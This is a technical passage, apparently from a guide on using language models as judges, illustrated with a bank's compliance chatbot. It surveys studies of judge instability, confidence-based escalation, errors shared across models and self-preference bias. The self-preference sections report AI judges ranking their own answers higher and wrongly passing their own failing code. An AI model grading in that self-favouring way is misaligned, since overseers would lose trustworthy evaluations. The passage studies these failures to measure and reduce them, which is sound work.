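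In a later experiment, GPT-5's scores under repeated sampling were so consistent, whether right or wrong, that flagging the inconsistent ones improved its accuracy only slightly. Grouping GPT-5 with two weaker models exposed more of its confident errors but also sent far more answers to people for review.

The researchers also describe an error that reruns would probably have missed. An earlier rubric deducted a point if a student did not "explicitly mention division by zero", and GPT-4o often penalised students who had written that you cannot divide by 0. It scored 45% of the answers to that question incorrectly. After the researchers reworded the rubric to accept any answer that somehow explained the point, the error rate was 14%, but that figure comes from a different model, so the wording may not account for the whole difference. The edit also relaxed the literal requirement, so it corrected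 the rubric rather than restating it. Still, if a model consistently misreads a phrase, only a prompt without that phrase can reveal the mistake.

### What an ensemble adds to a stated probability

If a single call can return a judge's confidence in its verdict, extra framings may be unnecessary. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University studied this possibility in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. Their main judge was Jev, a TypeSafe model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They used the highest probability as its confidence.

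Jev compared 1,850 pairs of answers in both orders and changed its verdict on 95 of them. When its confidence in the first order was below 0.6, it changed its verdict on 46% of pairs. The rate fell to 22%, 10% and 1.5% over the next three confidence bands. At a confidence of 0.9 or more, it did so on only 3 of 1,293 pairs. The confidence from one call was therefore enough to identify nearly all the verdicts that a second order would have changed.

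The test of rewording was much smaller. On 48 examples, a paraphrased rubric changed 4 of Jev's decisions, while 96 repeated requests changed none. The paraphrases clearly had some effect, but with so few examples, the true rate of changed decisions could be from about 2% to 20%. Four changes are also too few to show that confidence predicts paraphrase flips as well as it predicts order flips.

Jev's confidence also predicted errors. In a pool that added 3,000 judgments about whether an answer was supported by evidence, Jev was right on 55% of the items with confidence below 0.6 and 98% of those with a confidence of 1. The researchers also tested whether an ensemble that averaged the probabilities from both orders ranked errors better than one call did.

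| Judge | Order flips at a confidence of 0.9 or more | AUROC, one order | AUROC, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 3% | 0.863 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 0.817 | 0.905 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 70% | 0.692 | 0.833 |

Adding the second order did not improve the ranking for Jev, but it helped a lot for the other two judges because they often stated high confidence in verdicts that depended on the order. Suppose such a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first, and gives B 0.95 when B comes first. Each verdict looks safe alone, but A's average probability across the two orders is 0.5. An ensemble is therefore most useful for a judge that is confident when it shouldn't be. It seems reasonable to expect the same of rewordings, though Li and colleagues showed this only for answer order.

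The bank could test this on its own judge before paying for an ensemble by running two framings on a sample of replies and counting the flips where the first call stated high confidence. If there are almost none, a single call would find most of the same cases at a fraction of the cost. If the judge writes only "violation" or "no violation", there is no stated confidence to use, and the ensemble is the only signal available.

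Neither signal works when something in the text misleads the judge in every presentation. In one test, averaged over both orders, Jev was wrong on 7.9% of pairs where its confidence was at least 0.9 and the wrong answer was more elaborately written, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was more elaborate. On free-form responses with no reference answer, its confidence averaged 0.91, but it agreed with only 53.5% of the human labels. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 there, no better than guessing.

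### Errors that every framing shares

A judge has the same knowledge and training under every framing, so many of its mistakes recur across framings. If it lacks the information that a product is an investment, rewording the bank's policy without changing its meaning won't supply it. Self-preference can also persist under every wording.

Different models share many errors too, which is why the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* was worth so few independent votes. Shared errors are particularly common among confident verdicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared Jev with three LLM judges on 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, each with human ratings. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded criteria, and 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts on these 84 items repeated Jev's wrong answer. They estimated that independent errors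 would give 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label.

Jev, which writes no reasoning, and the three LLM judges, which can reason at length, were mostly wrong on the same cases. The researchers repeated the test with a second model of Jev's type, Perplexity's Decider. The LLM judges also made 86.5% of its confident errors, compared with 47.9% expected. Sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of the three LLM judges raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

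Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The raters may also have followed grading conventions that the judges' rubric left out. On a set of learner essays, 36.3% of the human labels were in the top two levels, but neither Jev nor any of the three LLM judges put more than 4.2% of its verdicts there. Rewordings with the same meaning would leave out the same conventions, so they would probably all produce the same low scores. On these essays, Jev's confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.49).

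The Carnegie Mellon results are more encouraging on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers. GPT-6 Astra corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors there. GPT-6 was much better at the reasoning these questions required, and Jev's confidence was often low when it was wrong. But confident errors followed the same pattern as in the rubric study. Across the pooled tests, Jev had a confidence of 1 on 2,332 items and was wrong on about 50 of them. GPT-6 was right or wrong together with Jev on all but two of these items, so it shared nearly all of those errors. When the item was a pair of answers, Jev had given the same verdict with full confidence in both orders.

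Rerun noise doesn't predict where different models will disagree either. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, used LLM judges to score emotional-support conversations. The noise was 0.095 when one judge repeated the same prompt and 1.439 between different judges, about 15 times as much. Across 2,565 scores, the correlation between the two was only 0.050. Even if a judge returns the same score twice, another model may give a very different one.

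Huang and colleagues overstate their result when they call the two kinds of noise statistically independent. With that many scores, even a correlation of 0.050 would be distinguishable from zero if the scores were independent. Two runs also give only a crude measure of noise, which would make any real correlation look weaker. And since both runs used the same wording, the result doesn't show whether flips between framings predict disagreement between models.

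Human labels can reveal errors that disagreement among framings misses. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), a team at the bank Wells Fargo, trained a predictor for each of ten judges. Each predictor uses features of the text, such as length, readability and topic, to estimate whether its judge will agree with human experts. For each new text, the system averages the scores of the judges predicted to be most reliable. These averages tracked human ratings better than a single judge or a fixed panel did. The same approach could help the bank identify a type of reply that its judge gets wrong under every framing, but the bank would first need labelled examples of that type.

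### What a split shows and what agreement leaves open

A short calculation separates the errors that disagreement reveals from those it can't. Suppose two equivalent framings judge a set of clear cases, each with one right verdict out of two. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be their error rates, $f$ the share of cases on which they disagree, and $b$ the share on which both are wrong. Every disagreement contains exactly one error and every shared mistake contains two, so

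$$\frac{e_1+e_2}{2} = \frac{f}{2} + b$$

Disagreement between framings sets a minimum on their average error rate without any human labels. If two framings give opposite verdicts on 8% of clear cases, they must be wrong on at least 4% of clear cases on average. This minimum doesn't apply to ambiguous cases.

Disagreement between different judges can also come from a vague rubric. When Huang and colleagues rewrote a rubric to ask for things judges could count, the spread between strong judges' scores fell by 85%. A weaker model, Qwen2.5 7B, barely changed, apparently because it still couldn't apply the rubric.

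Agreement among the framings removes the $f/2$ part of the error rate but leaves $b$, the rate of shared errors, unknown. With the same 8% disagreement, the average error rate could be 4% if the framings share no errors, or 14% if they share errors on a tenth of cases. In the example with 2,000 replies, 6.8% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with 10% of all verdicts, but the bank could estimate the 6.8% figure only by having people label some of the unanimous replies.

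The benchmark's labels may also be wrong. Li and colleagues had a team member review a sample from the test of whether answers were supported by evidence, without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. Jev and GPT-6 had both disagreed with the benchmark on 26 of the reviewed items. For 24 of them, the reviewer found that the evidence didn't support the benchmark's label.

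## Why a judge favours its own outputs, and why rewording does not reveal it

If the bank's chatbot and its judge run on the same language model, the judge grades text it might have generated itself. Self-preference may lead it to rate that text, or text from a related model, higher than its quality warrants.

Self-preference is hard to measure, because a judge that picks its own answers may be biased or may have written better ones. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from US physicians. The same models then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written each one. Claude Opus 5 put its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers. Its answers also had the best average rank across the whole panel, so better answers may explain some of that preference. Qwen 3.8 27B put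 its own answer above only 18.8% of the competing answers, but it still ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them.

Ansari and colleagues therefore keep the answer fixed and change the judge. If $r_{\text{own}}$ is the rank that a judge gives its own answer and $\bar{r}_{\text{others}}$ is the average rank that the seven other judges give the same answer, the bias is

$$D = \bar{r}_{\text{others}} - r_{\text{own}}$$

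| Judge | Competing answers ranked below its own | Places gained ($D$) | Own score minus others' score (0 to 5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. Raw scores can hide this preference. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did but ranked them much higher, as a strict grader would if it were slightly less strict with itself.

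The average is a little inflated, because the other judges also favour their own answers and so push everyone else's down. If every judge moved its own answer up by exactly one place, $D$ would average 1.14. More importantly, the other judges' rankings aren't a measure of truth, and physicians had not yet finished reviewing the answers. The gap therefore shows that judges consistently disagree with one another about their own answers, but it doesn't show which judges are right.

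### Recognition, familiarity and shared mistakes

Two papers from 2024 proposed the best-known explanations. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng studied news summaries and found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it favoured them. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed familiarity instead. They found that judges gave higher ratings than people did to text with low *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. For a text of $N$ tokens,

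$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/4, the text's perplexity is 4. A model writes by choosing likely tokens, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. A judge that rewarded predictable text would favour its own outputs even without recognising them.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from a set of 200, and did this 30 times. The elements were single sentences that none of the models had written for the task, but a simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. The same models then scored all 300 selections on seven-point scales.

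Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the average advantage was 0.18 points. It disappeared when they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Because the judges varied widely, an average near zero could still hide opposite biases. The result is good evidence that judges don't generally prefer their own selections, but it doesn't rule out a preference for their own prose.

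In a second experiment, the prompt described a selection either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. The self-label raised scores by 0.43 points on average, regardless of who had made the selection, and scores rose for all ten judges. The effect was smaller in a repeat of the test with research proposals, where the self-label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered the scores for feasibility.

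In the medical study, by contrast, naming the models slightly lowered the average $D$ on 200 questions, from 1.24 to 1.15. The effects may differ because "your own selection" identifies the judge's own work, while a model's name does so only if the judge knows its own name. Most of the bias in the medical rankings didn't depend on a label.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested both explanations, recognition and familiarity, on computer code. They asked nine judges to say whether they had written each output. Among the outputs they claimed, the judges wrongly passed their own failing code 1.88 times as often as failing code from unrelated models. Among their own outputs that they didn't claim, the ratio was 0.72. This seems to support recognition, but a judge may be more likely to claim code that it assesses as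 correct, and it would pass that code for the same reason. Familiarity explained the bias less well, since the ratio was still 1.48 among the most predictable quarter of outputs.

A simpler mechanism is that a model makes the same mistake when it writes and when it judges, without recognising its own output or preferring familiar text. If a model wrongly treats a function as able to handle an empty list, it may write code that relies on this and later approve the code for the same reason. If the bank's model fails to identify a product as an investment, it may recommend the product as a chatbot and pass the recommendation as a judge. This would look like self-preference in the results, and disguising the author's style wouldn't fix it.

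### Criteria that a program can check

In their main experiments, Pombal and colleagues used criteria that a program can check, so the right verdict was clear. The IFEval benchmark has instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench has coding problems, and each unit test served as a criterion. Twelve models produced outputs, and the same twelve judged them one criterion at a time.

Let $O(J,G)$ be the share of failed criteria that judge $J$ wrongly marks as met in the outputs of model $G$. The measure of self-preference is

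$$R = \frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over models from other families}}$$

A judge that wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5, so it's 50% more likely to pass its own failures than those of other models. These are the ratios for the largest judges, including those on HealthBench, whose criteria a program can't check.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
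|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

The evidence is much stronger for code than for simple instructions. On IFEval, only two of the twelve ratios were detectably different from 1. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 wasn't one of them, because GPT-5 made too few mistakes there.

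GPT-5's ratio of 20 also needs careful interpretation. GPT-5 was right on 97% of the coding criteria, so the denominator is very small. Its failures may also be harder to spot than those of weaker models. To test whether this explains the ratio, Pombal and colleagues grouped outputs by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups, so difficulty explains only part of the effect. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio fell from 6.0 to 1.1 in the hardest group, though it stayed higher in the others. This control doesn't account for bugs that are hard to see only for the model that wrote them.

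HealthBench has no answer key, so the researchers used a majority vote of five large judges from different families as the reference. After adjusting for each judge's usual leniency, Gemma 3 4B overrated its own total score by almost 11 points out of 100, and GPT-5 overrated its own by more than 4. Six other judges, including two Llama models, also overrated Gemma 3 4B by 3 to 5 points, so about 6 to 8 of the 11 points are specific to Gemma judging itself. Even GPT-5's 4 points could change the order of leading models.

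Self-preference was stronger on criteria that penalise something bad, and on communication and emergency referrals, than on accuracy, so a rubric's content can matter. More reasoning didn't help on IFEval, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 0.98 by default and about 1.6 with reasoning effort set to low, medium or high.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

Another approach is to compare only answers that are about equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 questions. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale.

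Each of the 20 models then compared its own answer with an equal one, in both orders. Let $\rho$ be the share of pairs in which it picked its own answer both times. Picking an answer twice also requires a judge that isn't swayed by the order, so the researchers had each judge compare equal answers by two other models, one of which they designated in advance. If $\rho_0$ is the share in which the judge picked the designated answer both times, the bias is

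$$\beta = \rho - \rho_0$$

LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest value, at 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had values near zero.

Although the method needs few resources, it removes less than Yang and colleagues claim. They argue that subtracting $\rho_0$ cancels a judge's preferences about length and style. But the designated answer is just one of two interchangeable answers by other models, so on average a judge will pick it in half of the pairs where its choice is consistent, whatever style it prefers. If a judge prefers long answers and also writes them, it will often pick its own, while $\rho_0$ stays at half its rate of consistent choices. $\beta$ will then be positive even if authorship has no effect.

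The "equal" answers may also differ in quality, because the two scoring models disagreed by 0.54 points on average, twice the permitted gap. A value near zero doesn't mean a judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.001, but it was mostly choosing by position, since it picked the same answer in both orders on only about 1% of the pairs by other models.

### How much of the effect is ordinary error

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies counted ordinary judging errors as self-preference. Those studies measured how often a judge voted for its own answer when that answer was worse. But a model that can't solve a problem may also be bad at judging answers to it. If it guesses, it will vote for its own wrong answer half the time even if it has no bias.

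Their control replaces the judge's answer with another model's answer to the same question. Both answers must have lost to the same reference answer. If $s(\text{own})$ and $s(\text{other})$ are the probabilities that the judge votes for each losing answer over the reference, then

$$\text{self-preference} = s(\text{own}) - s(\text{other})$$

Here are some results from multiple-choice questions (MMLU), mathematics (MATH-500) and news summaries (CNN/DailyMail).

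| Judge and task | Vote for its own losing answer | Vote for another model's losing answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH-500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 points |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 points |

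Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. In mathematics, seven of 11 judges had no self-preference left. More remained when judging truthfulness and instruction following, and the Qwen 2.5 models showed self-preference fairly consistently.

The 89.6% applies to a measure that counted every wrong vote a judge cast for its own answer as bias. It shouldn't be subtracted from results such as Pombal and colleagues' ratios, which already compare a judge's errors on its own outputs with its errors on others'. Expressed as a similar ratio, the remaining 10.4% means that judges voted for their own losing answers roughly 12% more often than for another model's. Qwen 2.5 72B did so 45% more often on MMLU. The two papers' findings therefore differ less than their headline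 figures do, except on code, where GPT-5's ratio is far higher than any of the earlier models'.

The last row of the table covers the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used. GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own losing summaries than for other models' losing summaries, which counts against the original finding. But GPT-5 decided which summaries had lost, and there were only 59 of them. GPT-4 voted for another model's "losing" summary two thirds of the time, so the two models may have applied different standards.

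The control can't rule out that the other model's errors were easier to see. The researchers checked this by using only replacement answers with the same mistake as the judge's own answer. The results were similar but less precise.

### Isolating the effect with a regression

A regression can estimate several such influences at once. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* proposes Bayesian generalised linear models for this. These models use a weighted sum of factors, such as who graded the text and how long it is, and each weight estimates one factor's contribution to the grade. A link function converts the sum into the kind of grade the judge returns, such as a probability of passing. Bayesian estimation gives a range of plausible values for each weight rather than a single number, which is useful when data are scarce.

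For the bank, a model of this type could be

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{pass}) = q_{\text{author}} + l_{\text{judge}} + s_{\text{judge}} \times \text{own}$$

where $q$ is the quality of the author's replies, $l$ is the judge's leniency, and "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the reply and 0 otherwise. Self-preference is $s$. The bank can estimate it only if it has the right data. Suppose it tests chatbots built on two models, A and B, with these invented pass rates.

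| Grader | Replies by A | Replies by B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Judge B | 65% | 65% | 0 points |
| Compliance officers | 70% | 62% | 8 points |

With judge A alone, the 20-point gap could be entirely due to better replies. Adding judge B shows that something is wrong, because its verdicts give a different gap. In simple percentage-point arithmetic, the 20-point disagreement is the sum of both judges' self-preference, but it doesn't show how much belongs to each. The officers' verdicts make it possible to divide that total. If A's replies really are better by 8 points, judge A favours its own replies by 12 points and judge B favours its own by 8. A judge from a third family could replace the officers, provided it treats A's and B's replies alike.

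### Five framings that agree on a wrong pass

None of these methods works by rewording the rubric, and the margin model shows why rewording alone would not reveal the problem. Suppose the chatbot tells a customer, "With $10,000, you'd do well to start with an index fund this week." This is a clear violation, with a margin of 1.2. Suppose also that the judge wrote the reply itself, and that self-preference lowers its lean toward "violation" by 2.0. The numbers are invented, and the example has no random noise.

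| Framing | Shift from wording | Lean if another model wrote the reply | Lean if the judge wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prohibition | 0 | 1.2, violation | −0.8, no violation |
| Exception first | −0.5 | 0.7, violation | −1.3, no violation |
| Prohibition repeated | +0.5 | 1.7, violation | −0.3, no violation |
| Synonyms | +0.2 | 1.4, violation | −0.6, no violation |
| Changed syntax | −0.1 | 1.1, violation | −0.9, no violation |

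The ensemble passes the judge's own reply by five votes to none, and the instability score is zero. If another model had written the same reply, all five votes would have been for a violation. Each framing shifts the judge's lean by at most 0.5, which isn't enough to offset a bias of 2.0 that applies under every framing.

Self-preference also changes which replies the ensemble flags. The framings would otherwise disagree on margins between −0.5 and 0.5, where the borderline replies are, but self-preference shifts the disagreement to margins between 1.5 and 2.5. "Put all of it into bank shares before Friday", with its margin of 2.0, would get a split vote, while milder but clear violations would pass unanimously. The flags would therefore expose some of the errors, but a reviewer would probably blame the policy's wording.

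The example assumes that self-preference is equally strong under every framing. If one framing weakened it enough, the verdicts would differ. None of the studies in this section tested equivalent rewordings and authorship together. Ansari and colleagues came closest when they removed the rubric and had judges rank answers to 100 questions on overall quality alone. The average bias was 1.26 places, compared with 1.22 when the prompt included the five criteria. If removing all the criteria makes so little difference, rephrasing them probably won't make much either. But the criteria were broad ones such as accuracy and completeness, so this result doesn't support Ansari and colleagues' more general conclusion that rubric design can't control self-preference.

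Yang and colleagues asked judges to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices. They report that this lowered self-preference by 31.5% on average. This is some evidence that instructions can affect the bias, though the procedure changes the task as well as the wording of the prompt.

The bank could test this directly by having several judges grade replies by several models under each framing, then estimating self-preference separately for each framing. If the estimates are similar and well above zero, the framings share the bias.

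### Judges from other families

The most direct remedy is to stop models from judging themselves. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests using one model family only for judging, never in the systems under test. The rule has to cover the whole family because related models share the bias. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed failed outputs from the other model in its family about 12 times as often as those from unrelated models.

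Using a judge from another model family removes the judge's tie to the chatbot but doesn't correct its other faults. The judge may still reward a style that happens to be common in the chatbot's replies. Families can also overlap when one model is trained on another's outputs, which developers don't always disclose.

A mixed panel reduces the bias but does not remove it. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges, one from each family, and calculated the same ratio for the panel. The table shows the results on LiveCodeBench.

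| Author of the code | Ratio when it judges alone | Ratio for the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Most ratios also fell on IFEval, but no change was statistically significant. The panel's remaining ratio of 4.18 for GPT-5 may partly reflect failures that were hard for every judge to detect.

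Some bias survives the vote because the biased judge's vote settles the result whenever the other four are split evenly. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 60% of its own failures, and each of the four other judges wrongly passes 20% of them. If their errors are independent, the majority will wrongly pass 12% of them. If the first judge also had a 20% error rate, the majority would wrongly pass 6%. The bias triples the first judge's error rate, but only about doubles the majority's.

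*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends dropping the vote of any judge related to the system under test, which would remove that influence. The bank should then start with an even number of judges to avoid ties. Dropping votes still wouldn't remove the errors that unrelated judges share. On criteria that every model had failed, the five judges' verdicts agreed more than chance would predict, with an alpha of 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench. Since the correct verdict was always "not met", the judges must have tended to mark the same failures as met.

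The regression published by Pombal and colleagues doesn't support their claim that including accurate judges is the main way to make a panel less biased. It predicts the average self-preference of a panel's members, not of the panel's vote, and it associates more accurate judges with more self-preference.

### Rotating judges

A panel of five costs five times as much as one judge. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, propose rotating the judges instead, so that each response gets only one judge and every judge grades equally often. For one evaluated model, they write the score as

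$$X = \mu + \alpha + \beta + \gamma + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu$ is the average score from the whole panel, $\alpha$ the effect of the question, $\beta$ the variation between responses to one question, $\gamma$ the judge's offset from the panel's average, and $\varepsilon$ the remaining noise. The offsets add up to zero across the panel, so they cancel if every judge grades the same number of responses.

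With $n$ questions and $B$ responses to each, picking a judge at random for every response adds

$$\frac{\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\gamma^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nB}$$

to the variance of the benchmark score. Rotation removes $\sigma_\gamma^2$ from this sum at no extra cost. In a test with five models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, the researchers measured how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice. It did so 51% of the time with a single judge, 33% with random judges and 20% with rotation, for the same number of calls.

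Rotation recovers the panel's average, which still contains self-preference. If one of five judges overrates its own model by one point, the model's average rises by 0.2. If every model on a leaderboard has an equally biased judge on the panel, all of them gain 0.2 and the ranking doesn't change, but a model without a related judge is at a disadvantage. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that rotation can't cancel a bias the whole panel shares.

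The method is also designed to reduce bias in averages. If the bank rotated five judges, one reply in five would still go to the judge that favours it, and that judge's verdict would be as biased as before.

### Hiding who wrote the text

Leaving the author's name out of the prompt has no downside. The label experiment suggests that this matters most when a system otherwise labels the text as the judge's own work, as can happen when a model reviews and revises its own draft. The bank should keep such labels out of the judge's prompt and check the conversation log for system messages that name the model.

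Hiding the models' names isn't enough, because the text stays the same. The judges in the medical study moved their own answers up by 1.24 places without seeing any names. Rewriting every reply in a neutral style before judging might hide more, but it could also remove the hint that makes a reply a violation. Rewriting wouldn't help if the judge passes a reply because of the same mistake that produced it.

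## What to do with an unstable verdict

The bank's judge flagged the reply about people her age as a violation in every run under the plain prohibition and in no run when the exception came first. The bank still has to decide whether to send the reply, and it wants to avoid the same problem with future replies. What it should do depends on why the verdicts differ.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

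Splitting the disagreement into noise and wording narrows down the cause. But when the framings disagree, people still have to read some of the replies to find out whether the policy is unclear or the judge is failing on a clear case. The bank could ask three compliance officers to read a sample of flagged replies separately and mark every verdict they find reasonable.

| What the bank finds | Likely cause | Remedy |
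|---|---|---|
| Runs disagree within each framing, and the framings have similar averages | noise | more reruns |
| Framings disagree, but the officers all give the same verdict | the judge's reading of the wording | a clearer rubric or a stronger judge |
| Officers disagree, or accept both verdicts | real ambiguity | a decision by the policy's owner, or a "both reasonable" label |
| Officers ask to see something the judge didn't get | missing facts | more context in the prompt |

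Rerunning the judge can stabilize a verdict with few runs only when the noise is mild. If the judge returns its usual verdict 80% of the time, a majority of seven runs matches that verdict at least 95% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, the same reliability takes about 65 runs, and the majority shows only that the judge leans slightly toward one verdict.

A clearer rubric might add, "A general statement counts as a suggestion if it answers a user's request for advice." That settles the reply about people her age, but it also changes what the policy requires, so the bank has to check the new wording against other replies. Rewriting a clause after every flip would be a mistake, because Weng and colleagues found that most flips caused by wording fall on clear cases and that different judges flip on different ones. Many flips are specific to one judge, and a stronger judge may be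 the better fix.

Rerunning the judge or using a stronger one cannot settle an ambiguous reply. Benchmark designers can label the case "both reasonable" and accept either verdict, in line with the work on rating indeterminacy. A live chatbot has to act, so the policy's owner should choose a default, such as holding back doubtful replies, and record it as a default.

### What a majority vote discards

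If the bank takes the majority across five framings and stores only that verdict, its log won't show whether the vote was 5–0 or 3–2. In the earlier invented example of 2,000 replies, this would hide a large difference in accuracy, since half of the split verdicts were wrong, compared with 6.8% of the unanimous ones.

On an ambiguous reply, the majority verdict also depends on which framings are in the bank. Three versions that stress the prohibition and two that stress the exception might produce "violation", and one more version that stresses the exception would produce a tie. The result would partly reflect the mix of framings, but readers could mistake it for a finding about the reply alone.

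The bank can still use the majority as its working verdict, but it should also store the answers under each framing and record what it did about any split. This log would provide part of the record that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found missing from forced verdicts.

### Escalation with a limit on errors

Escalation means passing a case from the judge to a stronger judge or a person. The obvious rule is to escalate when the instability score is above some threshold, but a threshold that someone picks by feel gives no assurance about the verdicts below it. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to choose one that does. Their judges compare two answers, and each judge returns a verdict only when its confidence $c(x)$ is at least $\lambda$. They choose $\lambda$ so that

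$$P\big(\text{verdict matches the human label} \mid c(x) \ge \lambda\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\alpha$ is the highest error rate the user will accept among accepted verdicts, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that an unlucky set of labelled cases leads to a bad threshold.

The method needs cases that people have labelled. For each candidate threshold, it counts the accepted cases and the errors among them, then calculates the highest true error rate that is still compatible with so few errors. Suppose the judge accepts 100 labelled cases and gets all of them right. If its true error rate were $R$, the chance of that would be $(1-R)^{100}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

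$$R = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.0295$$

so the 95% upper limit is about 3%. A perfect record on 100 cases therefore can't support a claim of 99% accuracy, which would take 299 accepted cases without an error. One error in 100 raises the limit to 4.7%, and five errors raise it to 10.2%.

In this invented example, the bank has 400 labelled replies and measures confidence by how many of the ensemble's 20 answers agree. It wants an error rate of at most 5%.

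| Accept the verdict if | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 20 answers agree | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| at least 18 agree | 280 | 7 | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| at least 16 agree | 330 | 13 | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| any majority | 400 | 30 | 7.5% | 10.0% |

The bank starts with the strictest rule and relaxes it until the upper limit on the error rate passes 5%. It stops at 18 out of 20, so the judge decides 70% of replies and the rest go elsewhere. For the rule in the third row, 330 replies aren't enough to rule out a true error rate above 5%, even though the observed rate is below that.

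Jung and colleagues measured how much this caution matters on Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4 agreed with the human label on about 78% of pairs when it judged every pair. They set a target of 85% agreement with $\delta = 0.1$, used 500 labelled pairs, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. Choosing GPT-4's threshold by its observed error rate met the target in only 54% of the splits. Their method met it in 91% and accepted 63% of pairs.

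That method also saves money by trying cheap judges first. A pair moves to the next judge only if the current judge's confidence is below the threshold set for that judge. Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 decided more than 80% of the accepted pairs, and GPT-4 decided the rest. All three models are old, but the calculation works with any judge.

### Where the confidence comes from

The limit on errors holds even with a poor confidence measure, but the judge then has to abstain more often. Jung and colleagues run the judge up to five times, with different example preference judgments in each prompt, and average the probabilities. When individual annotators' labels are available, each run simulates one annotator. This method resembles the multi-framing ensemble, but it varies the examples and keeps the rubric the same.

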